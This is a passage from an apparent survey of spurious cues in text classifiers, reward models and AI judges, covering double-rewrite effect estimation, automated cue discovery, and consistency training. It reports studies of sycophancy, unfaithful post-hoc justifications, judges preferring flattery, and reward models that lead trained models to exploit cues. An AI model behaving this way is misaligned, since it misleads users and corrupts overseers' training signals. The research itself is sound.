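In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a way to correct for faulty rewrites without listing the faults. Their method estimates how much an attribute of a text affects a reward model's score. They noticed that GPT-4o, when asked to change one attribute and nothing else, nearly always corrected typos too. If the original contains typos and the rewrite doesn't, the difference between their scores includes the effect of the typos. They therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the original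 attribute, and compare the two rewrites.

Let R(y) be the score of a text y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of it with and without the attribute. For a text that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a text that lacks it, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over all the texts is the estimated effect of the attribute.

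To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that began with one.

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of…" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite: "Great to see some of…" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite: "It was great to see some of…" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

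Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. With more added typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The estimates are provably right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting typos probably meets this condition, but a rewriter might violate it by adding politeness when making a text more positive and not removing it when making the text more negative. The second is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. The method therefore suits scores better than prediction flips, because the same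 change in score can flip a borderline prediction without changing a confident one.

On several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short answers suggested a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. Long answers may often get higher scores because they are better in other ways.

### What a pass means

A single flipped prediction shows that a classifier isn't counterfactually invariant, but no sample of pairs can prove that it is. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets, which can reveal a model's errors near a particular example but can't establish that it is always right there, because nobody can write every variant.

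A pass sets an upper limit on how often one kind of edit changes the predictions on texts like those in the test. This is useful if the limit is low and the edits resemble differences that will occur in use. But an average can hide a problem that affects only some texts. If all the flips in the airline's test involve messages about one city, a rate of 4% could mean that the classifier treats passengers from that city very badly.

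The result also depends on how the edit expresses the attribute. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which studies how language models simulate the susceptibility of different groups to misinformation, warns that a model with a low flip rate may still respond to demographic traits indirectly, through beliefs or other details associated with them. Replacing "he" with "she" in a job application leaves the applicant's school and hobbies unchanged, and a model could infer gender from those. In CheckList's tests, the commercial services always classified sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that these services were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

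### Finding cues nobody suspected

All of these tests start with someone naming a feature, so they can't find a cue that nobody has suspected. *UNMASK* avoids this by having a language model propose the cues as short programs. For MNLI, GPT-4o processed 5,000 training pairs in small batches and proposed 625 patterns, such as a hypothesis that contains "never", "no", "not" or another word from a list. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the programs matched their descriptions and sent faulty ones back for correction. Removing duplicates and programs that didn't work left 172 patterns.

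The method then counts how often each pattern occurs with each label. It keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in each of two separate parts of the data, then ranks them by the strength of the association, how common they are and how well they predict the label. The ten highest-ranked patterns go on to the next stage.

GPT-4o also writes the edits that remove each pattern. The pattern's program confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks whether the label still holds. A classifier counts as relying on a cue if removing it causes a statistically significant drop of more than 3 points, on average, in the probability of the associated label. The table shows the average drop for BERT on six of the ten cues.

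| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
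| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | No | No |

The method rediscovered word overlap, negation and length, which had taken researchers several papers to establish, and one full run cost less than $10. The verdict in the last row is weak because only 27 examples were available, which gave the test about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. Removing that cue lowered BERT's probability by more than removing the cue in the row above, so BERT may well rely on it too.

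The positive results may also be inflated by edits that changed the correct label. In a manual check of 50 edited NLI pairs, five no longer clearly had their original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a classifier that used no shortcut correctly lowered the old label's probability by 80 points in a tenth of the pairs, the average would fall by 8 points. The five cases were borderline, so the real distortion is probably smaller, but some of the effects in the table are below 8 points.

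The study also has no control edit. Reducing a pair to at most two shared words can require rewriting most of a sentence. The classifier is probably unusually confident on the original sentences because they come from its training data, so almost any rewrite might lower its confidence. The results on film reviews are somewhat reassuring, since removing words such as "superb" lowered the probability by less than one point on average. But those edits were much smaller, and an editor who has to preserve the label will replace "superb" with other praise. A length-matched paraphrase, as in Yang and colleagues' method, would show how much of the drop comes from removing the cue.

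When several cues occur in the same text, the editor removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. The method also can't find cues that are hard to express as a short program, such as a writer's style or the topic of a text. Some of the cues it finds may not be spurious. In classifiers trained to detect toxic comments, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any cue, and most moderators would want a classifier to use them.

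## Do prompted language models and AI judges show the same failures?

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT and RoBERTa, which learned each task from thousands of labelled examples. People now more often give a general language model written instructions, sometimes with a few worked examples, without training it on the task. Such a model can still respond to irrelevant cues, as can language models that developers fine-tune as classifiers or use to grade other models' answers. But it is often harder to tell where the cue came from, or whether the model should ignore it.

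### Models that only receive a prompt

The classic tests of NLI shortcuts are less informative about a prompted model because they target cues in training sets such as MNLI. A prompted model has not trained on these datasets unless they were in its pretraining text, so if it fails on HANS, word overlap in MNLI is not the obvious explanation.

Hiding part of the input can still show whether the rest contains clues to the answer. According to *PragMatch* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, Chi and colleagues found in 2025 that such models scored above chance on questions about diagrams even when the diagrams were removed. As with hypothesis-only scores, this doesn't show that the models ignore a diagram when it is included.

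Worked examples in a prompt may also introduce cues, because there are so few of them. One NLI prompt in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) has just two examples. The pair "I am open" and "I am friendly" is labeled "entailment", while the pair "My heart is broken" and "I am happy" is labeled "other". Every difference between these pairs predicts the label perfectly. For instance, both sentences start with "I am" only in the first pair, and only the second pair begins with a sad sentence. A researcher could test whether a model copies such a cue by asking the same questions after examples that pair the cue with the opposite label.

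Evidence is clearer that models respond to suggestions in the question itself. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that when a prompt said a famous professor favoured option C, models tended to choose C whether or not it was correct, then wrote a justification for it. In the 2026 study, models trained on artificial arithmetic problems skipped reasoning steps more often when the problem contained a shortcut to the answer.

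Irrelevant text can also strongly affect a model's answers. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for unrelated prompts that would steer a model's answers, for example towards even numbers. These prompts usually worked better than a direct instruction to pick an even number. The search kept only the most effective prompts, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary irrelevant text has such an effect.

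Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, tested a more realistic cue. They chose 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis, and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each one. With the summary unchanged, changing one word for the patient's gender altered between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease, and the rate was highest for hypertension.

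These rates are too high for clinical use, but some of the changes may have little to do with gender. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, a harmless paraphrase changed almost as many of DeepSeek-R1's answers as a gender swap did. In one of the two prompts, the stated gender may also have contradicted the pronouns in the summary.

Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings increased the total number of errors by 126. It corrected 12.9% of the wrong answers and made only 2.8% of the right ones wrong, but right answers were much more common. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the wrong answers but made 47.5% of the right ones wrong.

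Sakib and colleagues propose a method that tracks which answer the model favours at each layer. If the preference grows between an early layer and the last one, the method pushes the output towards that answer. If an early preference for "yes" fails to grow, the method pushes the output away from "yes", and if the layers disagree, it leaves the output unchanged. The method corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the right answers wrong, without anyone having to specify the cue. With the method applied, the gender swap still changed 38.0% of the answers about hypertension.

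### High accuracy, lower consistency

The newest models do much better on simple questions, but they are not always consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or parts of a picture. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

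The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The last column of the table shows what the stricter score would be if a model's errors were spread randomly across its answers.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
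| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The actual scores are much higher than the random scores, so the errors must be concentrated on particular questions. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with few errors on the other three.

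These results measure consistency but don't by themselves identify a shortcut. The variants don't isolate a cue, and some change the correct answer, so a family is not a set of counterfactual pairs with one label. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others when the text was identical. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects.

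The errors that most resembled shortcuts were those where a model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a crucial detail changed. These errors and those where the model accepted a false premise together made up 8% of the wrong answers, or less than 1% of all answers. They may be even rarer in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

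### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treated it as a failure of invariance in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They paired plain multiple-choice questions with versions in which the user also says they favour a particular wrong answer. The model should respond the same way to both.

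One way to train this is to record the model's answer to the plain question, then fine-tune it to give the same answer when the user's opinion is present. This is a form of label-preserving augmentation, but the label is the model's own answer, so nobody has to supply the correct one. Another way is to match what happens inside the network. The researchers penalise

average of ‖h(question with opinion) − h₀(plain question)‖²

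where h is the internal state of the model being trained and h₀ is that of the original model. The average covers every layer and the stretch of text at the end that the two prompts share. Veitch and colleagues' penalties compare groups of different texts, whereas this one compares two versions of the same text, which is much closer to the definition of counterfactual invariance.

As a preliminary check, Irpan and colleagues copied Gemma 2 2B's internal states for a plain question into the model while it processed the same question with an opinion added. The model then avoided the sycophantic answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying only one layer's states gave a rate of 65%.

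They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Fine-tuning on answers written by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results. They also used pairs to train models to refuse harmful requests disguised as, for example, role play. Matching outputs worked better than matching internal states on that task.

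The method can only make a model as good as it already is on plain questions, and if the model answers one of those wrongly, the training reinforces the mistake. In the sycophancy experiment, a model could also have done well by learning to avoid the user's suggestion, because that suggestion was wrong in both training and testing. The ordinary MMLU questions would not reveal this shortcut because they contain no suggestions, so a fairer test would include some correct ones.

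### Language models fine-tuned as classifiers

Fine-tuned language models are the most similar to BERT because they also learn from labelled examples, and they have similar problems. In experiments by Korakakis and colleagues, BERT-large scored 73.8% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI, about five points below T5-3B, which has about nine times as many parameters. On PAWS, the test with reordered questions, BERT-large scored 42.9% and T5-3B scored 51.2%, no better than guessing between two labels. Using a larger model therefore helped but did not remove the weakness.

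Gao and colleagues tested newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. After ordinary fine-tuning in their diagnosis experiment, Llama was 29 percentage points less accurate on case histories with a misleading suggestion than on those without one. Some of this drop may have occurred because the model already tended to follow suggestions before fine-tuning.

Stating the right principle in each training example raised accuracy under misleading suggestions from 37.0% to 43.7%, nearly as much as the more complicated method did. Stating both the right principle and the mistake to avoid lowered accuracy to 20.7%, about the same as guessing among the five diagnoses.

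They also fine-tuned models to detect toxic comments in data that mentions gender. Llama was right 88.3% of the time, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.93 for harmless comments and only 0.59 for toxic ones. Their method raised the F1 score for toxic comments to 0.77 for Llama and from 0.49 to 0.70 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Toxic comments may have been rarer in the training data, so the low initial scores don't prove that the models relied on words for gender.

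Cues can also affect what a model does before it answers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train models that could search the web or run code. Factual questions, for which searching is useful, were planted with a tag resembling a web index number. When the same tag appeared in maths problems, the measure of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 on one test set and 19.9 on another. Code-related tags planted in maths problems hardly increased the use of code on factual questions, although the planted imbalance was the same. *UNMASK* found a similar mismatch on MNLI between the strength of a correlation and how much the model used it.

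### What reward models and AI judges prefer

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers for which people have said which they prefer. If r is the score that the model gives an answer, the usual formula is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model favours a cue, a language model trained on its scores to write better answers may learn to produce that cue.

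This can turn a mild human preference into a very strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in part of a widely used training set, when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that used no other information about the answers could match this rate by adding 0.64 to the score of every answer with a list. But if two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the list always gets the higher score. Training a language model to maximise that score would encourage it to use lists all the time.

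Bharadwaj and colleagues tested which cues models favour, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness, with 100 pairs for each cue. They rewrote each answer twice, as in *RATE*, so that both versions would have the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the preferences of four reward models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

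The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those testing jargon and vagueness. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs testing lists, because people liked the lists too. The AI judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. All three judges are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better or worse.

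The study did not test position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. Position is the easiest of these cues to test, because swapping two answers produces an exact counterfactual pair without any rewriting. A reward model that scores answers one at a time can't have this bias.

### Training reward models on edited answers

To reduce these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given cue. They used GPT-4o to add the cue to the answer people had rejected, then trained the reward model to rank this version below the preferred answer.

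Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance barely changed on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. With 100 pairs per cue, the smaller changes amount to only three to five pairs for a typical model.

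The mixed results make sense because the cue appears only in the worse answer of each new pair, so the reward model can learn to penalize the cue instead of ignoring it. Penalizing vagueness is reasonable, but people often like lists. Balanced training data would also need pairs in which the better answer has the cue.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* edits answers to change the qualities that should matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, identifies qualities such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to respond to those qualities, much like training on label-flipping edits.

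To teach it what to ignore, the method takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. Both are now equally useless, so any difference in length or style should not affect the score. If p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer, the penalty for a tie is

−½ [log p + log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p is one half. Unlike paraphrasing, this doesn't require developers to guess the irrelevant cues or risk changing an answer's content. However, a reward model could learn to ignore length when both answers are off-topic and still favour the longer of two relevant ones.

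Training on edited examples raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 81.2% to 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. The largest gains were on questions about safety and reasoning. When the less capable Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits, accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 80.6% and 60.0% for ordinary training. The changes made in reWordBench, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, should not affect the meaning, but they still lowered the improved model's accuracy by 17 points.

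The researchers also had reward models pick the best of 32 answers to each question. GPT-4 preferred the improved model's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%. This is weaker evidence because GPT-4 is also an AI judge and may favour some of the same cues.

Another approach is to reward answers for fitting the question. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) estimates how well a response matches the intent of its prompt by trying to predict the prompt from the response. Adding this estimate as a training signal improved a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6%. Combining several reward models can also help, but according to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), it does not eliminate the problem.

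### Adding an invariance penalty

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied Veitch and colleagues' marginal and conditional penalties to reward models based on Llama 3 8B. The conditional penalty used "preferred" and "rejected" as its two labels. Because length has many values, they sorted the answers into bins by length and summed the differences between every pair of bins.

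In one experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of the questions. The marginal penalty reduced this share to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

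Wang and colleagues derived the marginal penalty from a graph in which people read an answer and then judge it. But in this experiment, whether an answer was preferred determined how likely it was to get the phrase. The phrase is therefore an effect of the label, so the conditional penalty suits this case under Veitch and colleagues' theory, and it did much better than the marginal penalty.

They also trained models to classify reviews after filtering the data so that positive reviews were tied to particular topics, such as food. In the table, bias measures how far a topic shifts predictions towards either label, so zero is best. The figures are averages over three topics for each dataset.

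| Reviews | Ordinary, accuracy / bias | Marginal penalty, accuracy / bias | Conditional penalty, accuracy / bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.6% / 13.9 | 97.4% / 3.8 | 98.4% / 0.6 |
| IMDb | 74.1% / 18.2 | 87.9% / 11.7 | 59.1% / 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 63.2% / 9.9 | 61.8% / 2.3 | 83.3% / 1.8 |

The conditional penalty gave the lowest bias on all three datasets, but on IMDb it left accuracy not far above guessing. Veitch and colleagues had a similar problem with BERT when the penalty was too strong. The ordinary models' accuracy is also low for such an easy task, even on biased data, so some of the improvement may come from more stable training.

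The penalties had less consistent effects on demographic bias. On questions that only imply a person's background, the average bias score fell from 0.224 to 0.107 with the marginal penalty and to 0.158 with the conditional one. But the conditional penalty raised the score for gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

Both penalties gave better results for length than subtracting points for long answers. The stronger the penalty, the higher the reward model ranked short answers. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as less length bias, though too strong a penalty would create a bias towards short answers instead.

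### Where the comparison with text classifiers breaks down

Researchers can count how often "not" appears with the contradiction label in MNLI, but they usually can't inspect the pretraining data of a leading language model, so they can't tell whether a cue was common there or whether the model had already seen the test. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which models did better on public maths problems than on equivalent private ones. The gap was related to how likely the models were to generate the public problems. A model that has memorised an answer can appear to understand the problem until someone changes a detail. Preference data is easier to inspect, and *UNMASK* found correlated surface patterns in one such dataset, but it did not test whether any reward model relied on them.

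Open-ended answers also have no single correct label. The conditional penalty compares texts with the same label. Among film reviews, "positive" means roughly the same thing each time, but "preferred" only means better than one particular alternative. The preferred answer to a hard question may be worse than the rejected answer to an easy one, so the penalty can compare answers of very different quality.

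Length and style can affect how good an answer is. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one is wordier, but it also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. A judge that prefers it may be responding to the extra advice. Length can matter but does not settle the answer alone, so in Joshi and colleagues' terms it is more like the word "not" than a director's name. The same is true of agreement with the user, since a judge that never rewards it will be wrong whenever the user is right.
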